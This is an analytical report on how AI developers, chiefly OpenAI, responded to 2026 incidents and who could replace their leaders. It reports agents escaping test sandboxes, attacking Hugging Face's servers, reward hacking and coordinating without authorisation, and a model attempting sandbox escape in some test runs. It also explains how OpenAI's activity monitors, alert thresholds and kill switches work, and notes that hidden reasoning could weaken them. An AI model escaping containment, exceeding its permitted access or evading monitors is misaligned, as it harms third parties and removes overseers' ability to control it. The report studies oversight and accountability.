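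METR's report gives evidence of a risk common to all four companies, but it was not designed to show which company was worst, and it can't show that they managed the risk equally well. Any participant could withdraw without the public knowing, and participants could remove private information. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend or that mattered little to its conclusions. Only Anthropic let a METR researcher work inside the company to look for weaknesses, which partly explains why more weaknesses are known there.

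### What a new chief executive could change

The shared contractor is the easiest cause to remove. A chief executive can hire another tester or require staff to check every outside test environment before running a model in it. That would probably have prevented the breaches in Irregular's tests, but not OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

Release schedules are also largely under a chief executive's control. Irregular's turnaround of two or three days and Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training tasks suggest that work was moving faster than the checks. Neither company has published a document linking a particular breach to a launch date, so the case against release schedules is weaker than the case against BP's budget cuts. But Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month in April, before any of these incidents became public, which shows that a developer's managers can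 choose to slow down.

Rising capabilities made old precautions inadequate. Anthropic has run hacking tests since early 2025, when carelessly giving a model internet access was less dangerous because models could do less with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A new chief executive could slow one company's progress or spend more on containment, but could not stop rivals from building more capable models.

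Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down, whether it keeps its leader or replaces them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down while his company was speeding up and preparing to sell shares to the public. His successor would face the same rivals and investors. Competition plausibly explains the haste, though none of the published accounts traces a particular mistake to it.

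A chief executive can voluntarily adopt strict rules, but cannot impose them on competitors or stop a successor from dropping them. The American government has encouraged developers to police themselves, and the transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union apply only once a company starts selling a model, according to 80,000 Hours. All of these break-ins happened during testing, and several involved models that were not yet on sale.

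Anthropic, Meta and Google have also each let a model reach the internet by mistake. If OpenAI's board considered hiring a successor from one of them, it would learn more from what each candidate did when staff last reported a warning, including whether the candidate stopped the work, than from where the candidate had worked.

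## How AI developers responded and who could replace their leaders

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt the systems in which it tests models, rewrote its rules for stopping a test and paused some of its training. It kept its chief executive, Sam Altman. PG&E's regulator also began with corrections that left the executives in charge, but it had decided in advance what would happen if those corrections failed, whereas OpenAI had no such schedule to follow.

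### Containment and monitoring

The agents escaped in July through a shared service that supplied software to many tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that untrusted code must now run in a more strongly isolated sandbox and that engineers have removed shared services that agents might exploit. An agent that breaks into one system should no longer be able to reach the internet from it. OpenAI moved its safety research into the new environments first, and in mid-August much of the work on its next model, Astra, had not yet moved.

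The company also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI reviewers that examine its reasoning and actions. If the reviewers find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computers, the company could do about a sixth less of that work, which gives a manager in a hurry an obvious reason to cut back on monitoring.

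OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying the records from July. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This was an easy test, because the company had already improved the monitor using what it learned from its investigation, as it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

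The 20 September escape was a fairer test, since nobody knew it was coming. A model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to detect suspicious activity after its agents reached the internet, so this is a large improvement if the company's figures are right. But the new containment had failed, and even 18 minutes can be too long. Fifteen outside systems had run malicious code from Anthropic's Mythos 5 within about an hour.

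False alarms could also undo the improvement. Suppose a monitor examines a million runs a week, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches all ten but also flags one in 10,000 harmless runs, staff will receive about 110 alerts a week, of which about 100 are false. Staff who keep stopping work over false alarms will soon be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers had done with some of their warnings.

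Better training might reduce how many escapes a monitor has to catch. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. That would still be 15 attempts in every 1,000 runs, so a developer can't relax containment just because a newer model behaves better.

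### The power to stop a run

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after agents had begun attacking the company's own network. OpenAI's technical report describes a new protocol that will list the kinds of behaviour staff have to escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and attacks on another organisation's security controls. In August OpenAI also promised to settle who decides on pauses, restarts and warnings to victims, but it did not name anyone.

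OpenAI also planned software that could find and halt tests across the company, and end them automatically if nobody answered a page. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which it described as a way to "track and stop AI workloads", according to the list of announcements in OpenAI's *Safety*. This seems to be the tool it had promised about eleven weeks earlier. David Robinson, the former employee who complained that a "kill switch" had failed to stop an agent, would presumably want to see it work. An outside tester could check this in an unannounced drill by starting a harmless agent that imitates an escape and timing how long staff take to stop it.

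The rules for restarting matter just as much, because the attack followed a restart on 7 July. After the attack, OpenAI examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. This is close to a "safety case", a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Offshore oil companies in Britain have to write one before they can operate an installation. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended before the largest training runs, but its August announcement doesn't say how strong that evidence must be, so an outsider could not check whether a run had met the requirement.

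### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work. Anthropic described its pauses at the end of August, and news agencies reported OpenAI's later pauses.

| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI: research use of its most capable models where they could run code or reach the internet | OpenAI restored a more limited route, then reviewed other work case by case |
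| By mid-August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic: outside hacking tests, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Anthropic reported the pauses on 31 August |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards |
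| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model |

A pause reduces risk permanently only if the company fixes something before it restarts. OpenAI used its pause to work on security, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. But a model escaped 23 days after the company lifted the hold on its largest training run. Although it isn't clear whether the escape happened in that run, OpenAI had restarted at least some training before its network was secure.

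OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about its managers because they gave up a planned launch. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits. An organisation that always put growth first would have been tempted to release it with a warning. OpenAI also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety. But it held back only this model. It published safety information for another, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Its leaders also had legal reasons for caution because California's attorney general was investigating, so nobody can tell how they would have acted without that pressure.

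### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic then agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research to assess its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in teams from METR and Apollo Research.

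People who work inside a company can follow up on a surprising document. METR and Redwood could hardly do this in August, when they had a fixed list of questions about one week. People working inside OpenAI are also the most likely source of independent evidence on whether its new safeguards work, since all the monitoring figures above come from the company.

Anthropic's agreement excludes the designs, or "architectures", of its models because the company considers them too likely to leak. This gap matters because most of the new monitoring depends on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and a different architecture could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who can't see the design may not learn in time that the monitoring is about to become less useful.

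The evaluators also cannot force a company to act. INPO had the same weakness at Peach Bottom until its president sent his criticisms to the directors, the co-owners and the insurer. METR would gain similar influence if it could write to a developer's board, investors and regulators without the chief executive's permission.

### A reorganisation before the attack

OpenAI changed the executive responsible for safety in July, but not because of the attack on Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) recounts Wired's 10 July report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. Chen (2026) also covered the change the next day in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers that same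 day, and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

In the memo announcing the change, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that the company was training models much faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly", and that safety work had become harder to coordinate than ever. He did not mention the hacking test, so the memo is not evidence of why staff restarted it on 7 July. But it shows that a senior executive had connected speed with difficulties in safety work before the break-in.

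Under the new structure, the safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. The company reasonably wanted safety staff to influence decisions about models earlier. The disadvantage is that one executive now answers for both research and safety, much as Linda Ham at NASA was responsible for the shuttle in orbit and for launching the next one. The conflict soon appeared when METR investigated the July attack. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's trade secrets, while Tomek Korbak, the company's technical contact for METR, worried that they would see too little.

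Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, and is the third person to lead that work since 2024. If the merger proves to be a mistake, the board would have to reverse it as well as find a permanent head. Otherwise, any successor would still report to Glaese, who would still have both jobs.

### The Preparedness team

At the end of July, OpenAI also reorganised its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

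The two sides agree on most of the facts. Separate leaders are now responsible for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said these leaders all report to Jain. The preparedness team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on the risks of self-improving AI. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) describes the changes as staff cuts, but TNW found no sign that anybody had lost a job.

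Having somebody who can put a team's findings together and object to a launch matters more than keeping the team itself. Specialists who work beside engineers may notice a danger sooner, but the July attack combined hacking, reward hacking and unauthorised communication, and a specialist responsible for only one of these could have missed how they fitted together. OpenAI's decision in August to treat Astra as possibly having critical hacking abilities shows that the company could still identify a serious risk after the reorganisation. It doesn't show whether Jain, or anybody else below the chief executive, could have stopped the model.

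### Three dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public around the start of October, is harder to interpret. After The Information published a story on 1 September about a new technique in Astra, OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Investigators asked Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected that somebody had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR analyse the July records. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

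OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the people it dismissed had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and had not lost their jobs for raising safety concerns. It said the messaging app Signal was not approved for such conversations, although using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him, which was for developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier and had reported the latest occasion herself. An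 OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its handling of the case may have discouraged others from reporting problems. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls for a slower pace with the dismissal of "the very people hired to keep us safe".

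OpenAI's board could find out whether the fear is widespread by having an outsider survey safety staff in confidence and by comparing the number of concerns they raised before and after September. It could also publish rules on what employees may tell an approved evaluator, which Korbak has asked for. A company will get much less from bringing in METR's staff if its own staff are afraid to speak to them.

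### Who could dismiss a chief executive

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But in practice the two boards are hardly separate. When the new structure began, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's.

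The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach. The committee's veto could not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. For decisions inside the company, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets an advisory group recommend safeguards, which executives can accept or reject under the committee's oversight. The committee could tell the other directors that it had lost confidence in Altman, but it would need their votes to remove him.

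Paul Christiano, one of the OpenAI board's newer members, might be willing to argue for changing the company's leaders if he thought it necessary. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined to strengthen oversight and described his decision as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He helped to develop one of the main methods for training language models, so executives would find it hard to mislead him about the technology.

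Anthropic's directors can dismiss Amodei, who is one of them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. The company was due to begin trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. A listing would let unhappy investors sell their shares easily, but Amodei would also face thousands of new shareholders who might resist anything that slowed growth.

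Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is nearly impossible to remove as chief executive against his will. He is also chairman, and his special shares carry about three-fifths of the votes. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Other shareholders can embarrass or sue him, and a board committee can warn him about a risk, but neither can force him out.

### Altman's removal and return in 2023

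A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to replace one, as happened at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Altman, explaining only that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The company appointed two interim chief executives in turn and brought Altman back within five days.

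The directors had the votes, but they could not run the company without its staff and its main source of money. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. The board might have persuaded them with an account of particular decisions, but it published none. By contrast, the letter that helped remove Philadelphia Electric's executives listed three years of dated warnings, and the regulator was keeping the company's reactors shut.

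The failed dismissal may also have weakened the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that three directors concerned with safety lost their seats and that Altman seemed to have been consolidating power since then, though he said he had no knowledge of what happened behind the scenes. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But the directors who commissioned the review had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought him back.

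Helen Toner, one of the four who voted against Altman, said in November 2026 that she would "of course" do it again and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She has an obvious interest in defending her vote. She also thinks people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy, so she wants different structures and more people involved in decisions. This argument doesn't depend on whether she was right about Altman, and appointing a new chief executive, however honest, would not address it.

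If the board tried again to remove Altman, it would have more evidence to show staff than the directors had in 2023, including OpenAI's own account of the July attack and METR's findings. It would also need a successor ready to start and enough support from employees and investors to survive the first week. Christiano and Kolter can prepare for this only if the board discusses succession before it loses confidence in Altman.

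### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a website that collects concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's honesty, the company's treatment of safety and its leaders' conflicts of interest. It draws mainly on press reports, court documents, company records and statements by former employees.

The collection is a useful index because readers can trace each claim to its source, but the sources vary in quality. A contract or court filing can prove what the company agreed to, while a former colleague's description of Altman's character may be sincere but wrong. Several entries about 2023 also come from the same small group of people, so the number of articles repeating a complaint overstates how many witnesses support it.

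The compilers were looking for reasons to worry, so their list can't show how OpenAI compares with other developers. It also predates the incidents of 2026. A board would learn most from entries that describe a warning, name the person who received it and give a date, because it could check them against the company's records. General complaints about Altman's honesty might justify questioning him, but they don't show that he let a particular safety fault continue.

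### What governments can demand

Governments have more power over the companies than over the people who run them.

| Authority | What it can demand | Power to remove a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Committees of the US Congress | Documents and testimony | None |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | None |
| California's frontier AI law | A published safety plan and reports of certain serious incidents; fines of up to $1 million per violation | None |
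| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety plan and incident reports; fines | None |
| EU AI Act | Information, access to test a model, and restrictions on its sale; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | None |

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A Senate committee can subpoena Altman and ask him under oath when he learned of the message board. His answer would fill the largest gap in the public record. A senator acting alone can only ask him to answer voluntarily. House Democrats have also written to OpenAI and Anthropic.

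In the White House accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to police themselves, but nobody can enforce the promise in court. The auditor and the board committee could still be useful if staff sent them warnings directly. However, OpenAI already had a board safety committee in July, and it did not prevent the attack.

Whether a developer must report an incident depends heavily on how the law defines one. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Google disclosed its break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. But the law as passed in 2025 counts a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, if this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that an attack on a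 website's servers fell outside both clauses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices relate to the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, so a regulator could at least compare what OpenAI did in July with the framework.

California's attorney general has sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants court orders, the return of money, any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it reported in August. The court might count violations differently and set far higher penalties. The court orders are the more serious threat because, Boone reports, the state wants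 a judge to make the company change its practices.

The unfair competition law also lets a judge appoint a receiver to prevent further violations. This would be extraordinary for a large, solvent company, and reports of the lawsuit don't mention a request for one. Receivership is still the closest any of these governments comes to replacing OpenAI's management, and it resembles the fifth step of California's scheme for PG&E. More realistically, a judge might require an outside monitor, or forbid certain tests until an independent engineer has approved the containment.

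State attorneys general can also influence OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to obtain conditions on the company's restructuring, including the safety committee's power to halt releases. They could press the Foundation to use its control over the company's directors. But they would probably have to prove serious misconduct to get a court to remove a director, and nobody has published such proof.

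### Calls to replace the leaders

By mid-November, no one was known to have explicitly and publicly called for a developer to dismiss its chief executive over the incidents of 2026. Toner's remark was about her vote in 2023. Robinson asked for a different safety culture and for experts from industries such as nuclear power. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote to OpenAI's board in October, after losing their jobs, and urged it to work with outside safety organisations. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates.

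Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that if the experiments had become unsafe "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware. But he called Amodei's warnings a distraction and did not propose new leaders.

OpenAI therefore faced no public demand to remove Altman. Its reply to California, that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, would be a weak defence against such a demand, because a company can respond badly to a problem its rivals share. A stronger defence would cite the launch Altman gave up in September, along with records showing who first argued for shelving the model and whether he had to be persuaded.
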